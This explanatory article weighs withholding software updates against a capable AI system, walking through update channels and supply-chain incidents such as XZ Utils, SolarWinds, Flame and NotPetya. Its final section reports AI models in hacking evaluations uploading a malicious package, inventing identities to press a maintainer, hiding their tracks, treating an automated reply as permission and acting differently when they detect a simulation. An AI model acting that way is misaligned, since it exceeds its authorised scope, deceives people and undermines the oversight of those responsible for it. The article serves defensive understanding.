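# Withholding software updates as a defence against a capable AI system

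## What does withholding software updates mean, and what is it meant to stop?

A software update is a change to a program that people already have on their devices. Vendors, the companies or volunteer projects that make and maintain software, send out updates to repair faults, close security holes and add features. Phones, bank machines, hospital equipment and web servers all receive updates, and many devices install them automatically.

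Withholding an update means keeping an available update off a system. People have done this for decades, mostly because updates interrupt work and sometimes break things. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (Ellis, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that operators of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and power grids, may put off even security-critical repairs for fear of a costly outage. Another reason to withhold an update is distrust of the update itself, because whoever controls its route to a device can change what the device does. If a capable AI system gained that control, the usual advice to install every update promptly would help it spread, which withholding is meant to prevent. But updates also repair flaws through which the same AI system might break in.

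### From a programmer's change to a restarted device

In an imaginary example, a programmer discovers that her company's document viewer runs certain text in a file's title as a command. She rewrites a few lines of the source code, the text in which people write programs, so that the viewer displays titles without running any of their text as commands. A colleague reviews her change, and it goes into the repository where the vendor keeps the code.

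A build server then turns the source code into the finished file that customers' computers run, and adds components that other people wrote. The vendor signs this file with a cryptographic key. *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the signature as a secure sign that the developer approved the software. A device can reject a file that lacks a valid signature. The vendor then publishes the file on a download server, and other servers may copy it and pass it on.

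Microsoft's *Windows client updates, channels, and tools* divides the remaining work on a Windows computer into four phases. The computer scans for updates by checking a server at random intervals, downloads what it needs, installs it, and usually has to restart. It runs the old version until the restart, so a repair can be on its disk for days without protecting it.

Larger organisations add their own steps before and after installing an update. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, advises confirming that an update is authentic before testing or installing it, because it may come from a rogue source or someone may have tampered with it in transit. The organisation then tests and schedules the update, installs it, and checks that the change has taken effect.

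The update channel consists of source code, build, signing, distribution and installation. Someone could alter an update at any of these stages, and attackers have already used several. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a page from a security framework for software producers, lists known cases by stage. In one, an attacker inserted two malicious changes on the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language. In another, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the site where customers of the firm Codecov downloaded its software.

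One update channel can also depend on another. If the flaw in the document viewer were in a component maintained by someone else, the viewer's vendor would have to wait for that maintainer's repair before fixing the viewer. *The Hidden Dangers of Outdated Software* (2025) describes a chain of responsibility in which a delay by the maintainer, the vendor or the user can leave a system vulnerable. Its example is the mass exploitation that followed the disclosure of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component.

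### Flaws, repairs and the time between them

The flaw in the imaginary viewer can illustrate the main terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow | The viewer runs commands hidden in a file's title |
| Exploit | Working code or input that uses a vulnerability | A file whose title makes the viewer send the owner's passwords to a stranger |
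| Patch | An update, or the part of one, that repairs a flaw | The rewritten lines in version 2.1 of the viewer |
| Zero-day | A vulnerability for which no patch exists yet | A thief discovers the flaw in February, before the vendor knows of it |
| N-day | A publicly disclosed vulnerability with a patch that some systems have not installed | The vendor discloses the flaw and releases version 2.1 on 1 March; on 10 March a law office still runs version 2.0 |
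| Patch gap | The time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system | The law office installs version 2.1 on 20 March, after a gap of 19 days |

Souppaya and Scarfone count any change to installed software as patching, even one that only adds a feature. The narrower sense in the table is more useful for the question of withholding, because a single update can contain both a patch and other changes.

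In February, only people who have discovered the viewer's flaw can use it, but from 1 March anyone can read about it, and anyone with both versions can compare them to see what the programmer changed. Souppaya and Scarfone note that risk usually rises at this point because attackers become more likely to develop exploits. Releasing a patch therefore protects customers who install it but may leave those who wait worse off than before. Worse, a vulnerability sometimes becomes public days, weeks or months before the vendor has a patch ready.

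### Who can withhold an update, and how

A person or organisation can withhold updates by refusing all of them, delaying each one for a set time, installing only selected ones, or holding each one until somebody approves it. In practice people combine these methods. For example, an office might delay new features for a year and approve security fixes by hand every week.

A private user can mostly only delay updates. Microsoft announced in *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) that users will be able to pause updates for up to 35 days and renew the pause as often as they like, starting with its volunteer testers. Someone who keeps renewing the pause has in effect refused all updates. Microsoft still recommends installing them shortly after release.

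The operator, meaning whoever runs a device or a fleet of devices, has finer control over updates. According to Microsoft's *Configure Windows Update client policies*, a Windows administrator can defer quality updates, which include the monthly security fixes, for up to 30 days, and feature updates for up to 365. The administrator can also exclude many driver updates and stop individual users from pausing updates. An organisation can also run its own update server. Microsoft's *Viewing and Managing Updates* says that updates collect on that server until an administrator approves or declines them for a group of computers. Administrators can require separate approval even for a revised version of an update they have already accepted. Microsoft's *Use the Window Update for Business deployment service* describes a way to bypass the waiting rules and deploy a security update immediately.

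Programmers act as operators when they fetch other people's components. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has a setting called minimumReleaseAge that blocks releases younger than a chosen age. This kind of rule is called a cooldown. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), the record of a meeting on supply-chain security, one participant described delays of a day to several weeks, which let the vendor deal with a faulty release before its customers have to.

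Some research supports installing updates selectively. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) compared update strategies against the record of attacks by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient attacking groups. It found that a company that has to test updates before installing them could, by installing only versions that fix publicly known vulnerabilities, perform just 12% of all possible updates with no significant change in its odds of compromise. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) draws a bolder conclusion from the same kind of comparison and calls for a "right to not update". The 12% figure supports skipping updates that fix no known vulnerability, but it does not show that a company could safely skip the fixes too. Operators also cannot always select individual changes. Each Windows quality update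 includes all the earlier fixes, so an administrator cannot install April's fix and leave out what Microsoft changed in March.

The vendor decides which updates are available. It can release an update to a small group before everyone else, or offer an edition of its product that gets new features less often. Microsoft offers one for cash machines and medical equipment, with new features only every two or three years. Manufacturers of safety-critical equipment may require customers to wait until an update has been tested and certified, and Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing it sooner may void the warranty. When a vendor ends support for a product, its customers get no more patches and are as exposed as someone who refuses all updates, though they did not choose this.

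A state acts mostly through the other parties. It can order operators to remove a product, require its approval before installation, or tell network companies to block a vendor's servers. US government customers had to remove the antivirus maker Kaspersky's products from their networks because of spying by a foreign intelligence service, according to *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Rules written for other purposes can also delay updates. For example, an organisation that may only use government-validated encryption cannot install an upgrade until the upgrade's encryption has been validated.

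### What a capable AI system could do

In this context, a capable AI system is one that can find flaws in software, write exploits for them and act over networks with little human help. It might follow the instructions of a criminal or a government, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it, but the owner of a device would face much the same attack in each case. How the system reaches the device matters more for withholding updates than what the system's aims are.

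A capable AI system could take over an update channel by stealing a vendor's credentials, tampering with the build server or getting hold of a signing key. It could then send out a harmful update under the vendor's name, as human intruders did to SolarWinds customers in 2020. CISA considers users of many products especially exposed because the products run with high privileges and communicate constantly with their vendors. A NIST report quoted in ITPro's *Software supply chain attacks are rife* attributes the success of such attacks to the "implicit trust" that people place in legitimate channels. Writing about human attackers in 2021, CISA judged that these attacks are often difficult because they typically take strong technical skill and long commitment. That difficulty is less reassuring now, because an AI system that fits the definition above would have much of the skill and might be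 able to sustain months of work with little trouble.

An AI system could also get harmful code into an update without a break-in, if the vendor uses it as a programmer. If its code contains a hidden function or a deliberate flaw but passes review, it will go through the build, receive a genuine signature and ship. Checks for tampering will find nothing wrong, because the vendor approved the file. Existing safeguards against this are weak. By its own account, SLSA "does not directly address" software from a malicious producer, and it offers no solution for closed-source programs. The closest human example it lists is a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who had permission to change the code and used it to redirect money. Review by a second person could have caught that change, but it is less clear how well review would work against an author better than the reviewer at hiding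 things in code.

The AI system could instead attack from outside, without using the update channel. It would search networks for devices with a known vulnerability, or discover a new vulnerability, and break in through the software already installed.

Withholding updates can protect against both a takeover of the update channel and harmful AI-written code, because an update that never reaches a device cannot change it. The protection depends on the form of withholding. Refusing all updates blocks any harmful ones that come later. Delaying updates helps only if someone discovers the problem before the delay ends, and requiring approval helps only if the person approving can recognise the problem. No form of withholding removes harmful code already on the device, and CISA notes that newly bought software may contain malicious code from the outset.

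If an AI system attacks from outside with a zero-day, withholding updates makes no difference, because there is no patch to withhold. If it uses an N-day, withholding leaves open the hole that the patch would have closed. Other defences exist, such as a firewall or switching off the vulnerable feature, but Souppaya and Scarfone point out that only a patch or a newer version removes the vulnerability completely without loss of function. Di Tizio and colleagues calculated that a company that waited a month to install updates would have 4.9 times the odds of compromise of one that installed every update on the day of release. For a company that waited three months, the odds would be 9.1 times as high. No real company updates on the day of every release, and the attackers in the data were people. An AI system that wrote exploits faster than those attackers did would make each day of waiting more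 dangerous.

Withholding updates tends to worsen the threat from outside, though not in every case. Installing a patch can create a new security problem while fixing the old one, and a device that skipped the patch would avoid the new problem.

Attackers can withhold updates too. According to CISA, an intruder who controls an update channel may stop a fix from reaching customers and then exploit the unpatched flaw. Fear of compromised updates can have a similar effect even when no intruder controls the channel. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) predicts that supply-chain attacks, or merely news of them, will make technical teams slower to install patches and, in the worst case, lead them to advise against patching altogether. An AI system that took over one vendor's channel and let this become known might therefore make other vendors' customers easier to attack from outside.

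## How can an update make a system act against its owner?

An update runs with the same permissions as the program it changes. If a program can read every file on a computer, code that somebody slips into its next version can read them too once the owner installs the update as usual. Attackers have delivered harmful code to devices through every stage of the update channel. The attackers in the cases below were people, but their attacks give some idea of how much refusing or delaying updates would help against an AI system that exploited the same weaknesses.

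### The author: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include its library, liblzma. Two releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer that bypasses its normal login. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates them to late February and 9 March 2024, respectively.

The backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. SSH does not use liblzma, but Debian and several other Linux distributions, which assemble complete systems from many projects' software, modify SSH in a way that loads the library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that when the SSH server started, the hidden code replaced a function that the server calls to check a user's key. He had not worked out exactly what the replacement allowed, but he thought it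 probably let an outsider get in or run commands, because it ran before the login was complete.

Someone reading the project's source code would have had trouble spotting the backdoor. Most of it was in two compressed files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked and activated them was in the release archives that distributions download and build from, but not in the public repository. The script also ran only under certain conditions, such as when a distribution was building a package. Freund suspected that these conditions were meant to hamper investigators.

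Checking the signature would not have helped either. In *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, Liguori (2024) concluded that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key. Freund considered whether an outsider had hijacked a maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because the person who committed the code had been active for weeks and had discussed, on several mailing lists, "fixes" for faults that the backdoor was causing. The project had apparently given a malicious person the right to change its code.

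Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it slowed SSH logins on his Debian test system. The logins were using too much processor time, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings on 29 March. Few distributions had adopted the new versions by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions. Linux Compatible lists advisories for Debian Testing, Arch, Kali, Gentoo and two early editions of Fedora. These reports don't include a count of affected machines.

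Someone who waited a week before installing each release would still have installed the backdoor, because version 5.6.1 had been public for 20 days when Freund reported it, and version 5.6.0 for about a month. Users of slower distributions were safe because they were still on an older version, mostly without having chosen to be. But they depended on Freund, who had installed the new version and noticed a half-second delay. If everyone had waited, the backdoor would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

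### The build: SolarWinds Orion

Organisations use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their computer networks. The attackers who compromised it in 2020 changed the code on the build server and left the source code repository alone. They had access to SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019, according to the company's filings, which are reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign* reports that in the trial they inserted harmless code into a version of Orion to see whether anyone would notice, and that it reached customers unnoticed.

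On 20 February 2020 the attackers put a tool called SUNSPOT on the build server. According to findings by the security firm CrowdStrike, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021), SUNSPOT detected when the server began compiling Orion and replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, SUNBURST. It included safeguards against making the build fail, since a failed build might have alerted the developers. The server then compiled the altered code and signed the result with SolarWinds' genuine certificate, so checking the signature would only have confirmed that the file came from SolarWinds.

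FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) analysed what SUNBURST did after installation. It checked when its file had been written to the disk and stayed inactive until 12 to 14 days after that time. It also stayed inactive if it found certain security analysis tools running. Once active, it contacted the attackers' servers with traffic that looked like Orion's own usage reports. The attackers could then instruct it to transfer files, run programs and switch off system services.

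An organisation that took the common precaution of installing the update on a test machine and watching it for a week would have seen a normal copy of Orion, because SUNBURST stayed inactive for its first two weeks. Leaving the file on a download server for a week would have achieved even less, because the two weeks began only when the file was written to the customer's disk.

Reports of how many customers the attack reached differ widely, partly because they count different things. SolarWinds first told regulators that fewer than 18,000 of its roughly 33,000 Orion customers might have installed the malicious version (Krebs on Security, 2020). In May 2021 the company explained that 18,000 was the number of customers who had downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds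 also estimated, from a sample of internet address lookups, that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers, and said this agreed with US government figures. The attackers still had an opening into thousands of organisations and could choose which to enter.

The affected updates came out between March and June 2020. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* says that the attackers removed their code from the company's systems in June, and that the company learned of the attack on 12 December. Before then, two customers had reported problems that SolarWinds now thinks may have been related. The company investigated both without finding the backdoor, once with the help of two outside security firms. FireEye discovered it while investigating a breach of its own network, according to CybersecAsia's *A Cozy Bear caused the solar winds to burst through Orion*.

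A customer relying on delay would have had to wait more than eight months after the first malicious updates. Refusing the affected versions would have kept the SUNBURST backdoor out, but people dispute whether customers who had not updated were safer overall. SolarWinds' remedy was another Orion update, so customers who had installed the backdoor could close it only by trusting the company that had delivered it.

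### The signature: Flame

In May 2012, security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, a spying program that could pass as a genuine Windows update. Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, called this a long-standing nightmare for security engineers. The attackers disguised Flame this way without breaking into Microsoft's build system or stealing its main signing key.

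A Windows computer accepts signed code if the signer's certificate, a document linking a key to its holder, leads back through a chain of other certificates to an authority that Windows already trusts. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes a weak point in that chain. A licensing service for remote desktop software issued certificates to anyone who enrolled, and these led back to Microsoft's own root authority. On versions of Windows older than Vista, an attacker could use such a certificate to sign code directly. Vista and later versions rejected the certificate because it contained a field that they could not process, and they were required to process that field before accepting it.

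The attackers needed a certificate without that field, but the licensing service would not issue one, so they exploited a weakness in MD5, a method of reducing a document to a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so a signature on one document is also valid for any other document with the same fingerprint. The attackers prepared two certificates with matching MD5 fingerprints. The service signed the first, a normal licence certificate, and the attackers copied the signature onto the second, which lacked the field. They had to predict everything the service would write in the certificate, which was possible because its serial numbers and validity dates followed a pattern.

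An attacker with the forged certificate also had to get between the computer and the real update service, a Microsoft director said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Lemos (2012) reported in *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* that Flame did this from inside a victim's network, where one infected machine could offer fake updates to the others.

Microsoft called the attacks highly targeted (Microsoft, 2012) but gave no number of victims. The forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010 to 19 February 2012, so the attackers may have had up to two years to sign code with it. It had expired about three months before researchers announced the discovery.

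Refusing Windows updates would have blocked this route into a computer, but waiting a week to install them would probably have done little. Flame's fake update existed only on the networks where the attackers used it, so nobody outside was likely to examine it and warn others.

Refusing updates also became risky once the attack was known. Microsoft released an emergency update that made Windows reject the forged certificate and every other certificate from the same licensing authorities. It hurried partly because copycats could attack older versions of Windows without the difficult mathematics. An owner who stopped updating Windows after hearing about Flame would have had a computer that still trusted those authorities.

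### Distribution: M.E.Doc and Notepad++

On 27 June 2017 a program now known as NotPetya began encrypting computers in Ukraine and then in other countries. It demanded a ransom, but its creators had made it very unlikely that victims could recover their data, because they wanted to do damage. The first infections came through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used.

ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found a backdoor in at least three of that year's updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program. The attackers had built it into one of the program's normal components and attached it to the function that checks for new versions. Whenever M.E.Doc asked its vendor's server for updates, the backdoor sent along the official registration number of each company whose accounts were on the computer, so the attackers could tell whose machine they had reached.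 Their commands came back through the same server, and to a firewall the traffic would have looked like an accounting program contacting its own vendor.

The attackers probably had access to more than the distribution server. ESET thought they must have had M.E.Doc's source code to hide the backdoor so well. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, suggests that they may also have compromised the signing keys. The first backdoored update went out 74 days before the outbreak that exposed the backdoor. Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* reported that thousands of companies were infected.

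M.E.Doc's update history shows that a customer's exposure can depend on when they update. Backdoored versions came out on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, with clean ones in between. The attackers used the backdoor at least twice, for a smaller ransomware attack on 18 May and for NotPetya on 27 June. Readers can use ESET's dates to work out which version different customers would have had on each day.

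| Customer's habit | Version on 18 May | Version on 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Installed every update at once | Clean (released 17 May) | Backdoored (released 22 June) |
| Installed every update a week late | Clean (released 10 May) | Clean (released by 20 June) |
| Stopped updating after the 15 May version | Backdoored | Backdoored |
| Stopped updating before 14 April | Clean | Clean |

In May, customers who updated at once probably escaped the ransomware by doing so. ESET suspects that the clean version of 17 May took the attackers by surprise, and that most customers had already installed it when the ransomware went out a day later. In June, installing updates at once exposed customers, while a week's delay would have kept the backdoor out. The worst policy was to stop updating just after installing a bad version, since this left the backdoor in place. The week's delay would have worked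 partly by luck, because the attackers chose when to strike and could have held NotPetya back for another week if most customers had been a week behind.

A company with a clean copy of M.E.Doc could still be infected, because NotPetya could also spread between computers through a flaw in Windows networking. Deutsche Telekom's *Petya or NotPetya* advised customers to block M.E.Doc's compromised update server and to install the latest Microsoft patches. A company that reacted to the news by stopping all its updates would have gone without those patches.

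The attack on Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, was closer to a pure distribution attack. The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) reports that the developer, Don Ho, said the attackers had compromised his hosting provider and had not used any flaw in the editor's code. They intercepted requests from the program's updater and redirected some of them to their own servers. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government, reports that the attackers targeted particular users and cites an attribution to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese hacking group. The updater accepted the substitute files because its verification controls were weak, according to TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers*.

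The hijacking lasted from June to December 2025. According to the hosting provider, as relayed by Tech2Geek's *Notepad++ confirms supply chain attack via web host*, routine maintenance cut off the attackers' direct access to the server in September, but they still had valid passwords for internal services and went on redirecting traffic until 2 December. Around then, victims began to trace break-ins back to the editor. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three affected organisations in early December, all with interests in East Asia. He had spoken to only a few victims, so the real number may be higher.

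Waiting a week before installing each new version of Notepad++ would not have stopped the attack, because the attackers replaced the file at the moment of download and left the public release untouched. Switching off the updater would have worked, and getting new versions another way probably would have too. University of Michigan's *ITS IA Advisory* (2026) told people to download the repaired version and run the installer themselves instead of using the program's update feature. This let them get the patch without trusting the part of the channel that had failed.

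### No attacker: CrowdStrike's faulty update

The largest disruption of the six was accidental. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which makes security software for businesses, sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers question CrowdStrike exec over July IT outage* (2024). The crashes affected banks, airlines and US government agencies, among others.

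Many CrowdStrike customers had a setting that was supposed to protect them from bad updates, but it covered only new versions of the company's program, the Falcon sensor. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could choose to run the newest version or stay one or two versions behind. New versions came out occasionally, and CrowdStrike tested them extensively and rolled them out gradually. Between versions, the company also changed the sensor's behaviour by sending out small data files, called Rapid Response Content, which described suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for.

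Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, later told Congress that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day. According to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), he said each went to all customers in one session, with less quality control than a code update. A customer who had deliberately stayed two versions behind still received several content updates a day, as soon as they were released.

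CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows how a data file could crash a computer. In February 2024 the company added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. One of the new rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, it went past the end of its list. Because part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

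The flaw was therefore already on customers' machines, in program code that had passed its tests, and the data file only triggered it. This is why holding back new program versions gave so little protection. The faulty file affected every Windows computer that received it while running sensor version 7.11 or later. Version 7.11 had been available since 28 February. CrowdStrike does not say how many of the crashed machines were set to run older versions, but a customer two versions behind would have been running an affected sensor by July if CrowdStrike had released at least two newer versions since February.

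The airline Delta, which cancelled 7,000 flights, has sued CrowdStrike. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's claim that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so CrowdStrike's access to its computers was unauthorised. CrowdStrike replies that its contract allowed it to update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. A judge in Georgia let the claim of computer trespass go ahead without deciding whether it was true.

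Of all the cases here, a delay would have worked best in this one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that connected later were unharmed. Customers could have avoided the crash by holding content updates for two hours, but CrowdStrike did not offer that choice before July 2024. It has since begun sending content to small groups of computers first, and customers can decide where and when to install it.

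Anyone who wants to withhold a product's updates therefore has to find out every way in which its vendor can change what it does, including through files that the vendor describes as data or configuration. Holding those files back also weakens protection. CrowdStrike's content updates are meant to help the sensor recognise new kinds of attack, so a customer who held each one for a week would be relying on week-old information to detect intruders. Tomer Weingarten, who runs the rival firm SentinelOne, argued after the outage that security products should depend less on constant updates and more on what is already built into the device. He had a commercial interest in making that argument, but a sensor designed that way would lose less protection when its owner delayed an update.

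## Have AI systems attacked or written software updates?

By late 2026 an AI system had published a malicious package on a real software site, and another had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Both were taking hacking tests, and nobody had told them to attack real targets. A bot that called itself an AI agent had broken into several well-known projects. AI systems were also writing much of the ordinary code in some vendors' updates.

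### A malicious package on a real download site

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests their hacking ability before release. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real organisations instead. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left a connection open.

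In one of these cases, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real computers had already downloaded and run it. One of them leaked login credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time.

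In a September reassessment, Anthropic said it believed all 15 computers belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. A programmer who waited a day before installing any new release could not have installed this one. As with XZ Utils, though, waiting works only if somebody else tries new releases first, and here the firms that did so were the victims.

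Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour changed between July and September. At first it said the model had believed the internet was part of the exercise. It then showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic now calls the model's reasoning biased and its conduct reckless, though it found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. When researchers replayed parts of the attack, the model continued despite hints that the target was real, but an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

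### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported an attempted attack on source code, an earlier stage of the update channel. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents (AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves) internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

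Agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

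If the maintainer had agreed, the malicious code could have gone out in the project's next release. The XZ Utils attacker could make changes without anyone's approval, whereas this agent was an outsider. All of the unsanctioned activity took place within four days, from 25 to 28 July. AISI credited human review with stopping the worst outcomes but thought it had only narrowly done so in several cases.

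The design of the exercise partly explains the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The design is not the full explanation, because in other runs an agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

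### The hackerbot-claw attacks

In late February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw attacked projects on GitHub, where many programmers keep their source code. SC Media said it had compromised at least half a dozen widely used projects, including some from Microsoft and Datadog, and had reportedly scanned about 47,000 repositories for weaknesses. Sharma's (2026) analysis for the security firm StepSecurity, *hackerbot-claw*, found that the bot had run its own code in several projects' automated build systems. It also stole a credential that allowed changes to one of GitHub's most popular repositories.

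The worst-affected project was Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. According to the blogger Robert, malicious versions of Trivy's extension for code editors were available for about 34 hours. A former Aqua employee revoked the credential for publishing new versions, and Robert found no public trace of stolen data. Of the incidents described here, this came closest to a hijacked update channel, because people who already had the extension could have received a harmful version under its usual name. With a one-day cooldown, they could still have installed the first malicious version for about ten hours, while a two-day cooldown would have blocked it.

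It is less certain that an AI system did this on its own. The account's description called it an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but anyone could have written that. Robinson's (2026) security advisory to open-source projects, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, also called the campaign autonomous. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* quotes a Trivy maintainer who concluded from the project's logs that the same attacker had probably used a different account about five hours earlier. That attacker could have been the bot itself, or a person who prepared the attack and then let the bot run.

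### Attacks in simulations

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before OpenAI released the model. The software projects, developers and internet in the test were simulated, and the cyber classifiers were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of the test.

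| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

These rates depend on skill as well as willingness, since a model that tried an attack and failed would not count. Skill probably doesn't fully explain them, though. According to AISI, Astra also engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It deceived simulated developers with fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

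Astra often asked for permission before attacking, whereas the two older models never asked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

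In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, because a model might respect limits more often in everyday programming and still break them more often in a hacking exercise, especially with its filters off. AISI pointed to a different weakness in its test, that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

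Anthropic had the same difficulty when it rebuilt the PyPI incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The percentages from AISI and Anthropic therefore do not predict how often a model in normal use would attack a real update channel, but they do show that the behaviour recurs when researchers recreate similar conditions.

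### AI systems as ordinary authors

Google said in April 2026 that AI had written 75% of its new code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's repositories in May. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these figures. Both companies sell AI systems that write code, so they benefit from reporting a high share. They may also differ in how they count lines that an AI system drafted and a programmer corrected.

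Even if the true shares are somewhat lower, a customer who refused every update containing AI-written code would have to refuse most updates from these vendors, because one update usually combines many changes. If each change independently had a 75% chance of being written by an AI, an update with only five changes would have a 99.9% chance of containing AI-written code. Real changes are not independent, and some products may contain much less AI-written code, but the chance still rises quickly with the number of changes.

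The refusal would also be hard to reverse. A new version normally keeps most of the previous version's code, so AI-written code added in March would usually still be there in June. A customer who rejected the March version because it contained AI-written code would have to reject the later ones too, and would miss any patches in them. Customers also have no reliable way to identify AI-written code, because a finished program does not normally show who wrote which part.

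Knowing that an AI wrote an update would help little in judging whether the update was harmful. Suppose AI wrote 75% of a vendor's harmless updates. Even if it also wrote all the harmful ones, learning that an update was AI-written would multiply the odds of harm by only 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A customer who had put the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 should then raise it to about 1.3 in 10,000. As the share of AI-written code grows, authorship becomes even less informative.

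The incidents do not show that AI systems hide harmful functions in the code they write for vendors. In the tests by Anthropic and AISI, the models were working on hacking tasks without their usual filters. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, and it acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning about Mythos 5.

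AI authorship creates some risks of its own. Many vendors may use the same model, so a flaw it tends to write could appear in many products at once. An attacker could also try to manipulate a vendor's AI programmer. In the AISI incident, the agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. Robert cites the security firm Socket's finding that the malicious Trivy extension targeted AI agents on programmers' own computers. A vendor can reduce these risks by reviewing every change before release, although that depends on how well people or other AI systems can recognise harmful code.

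### No known takeover of a major vendor's signed updates

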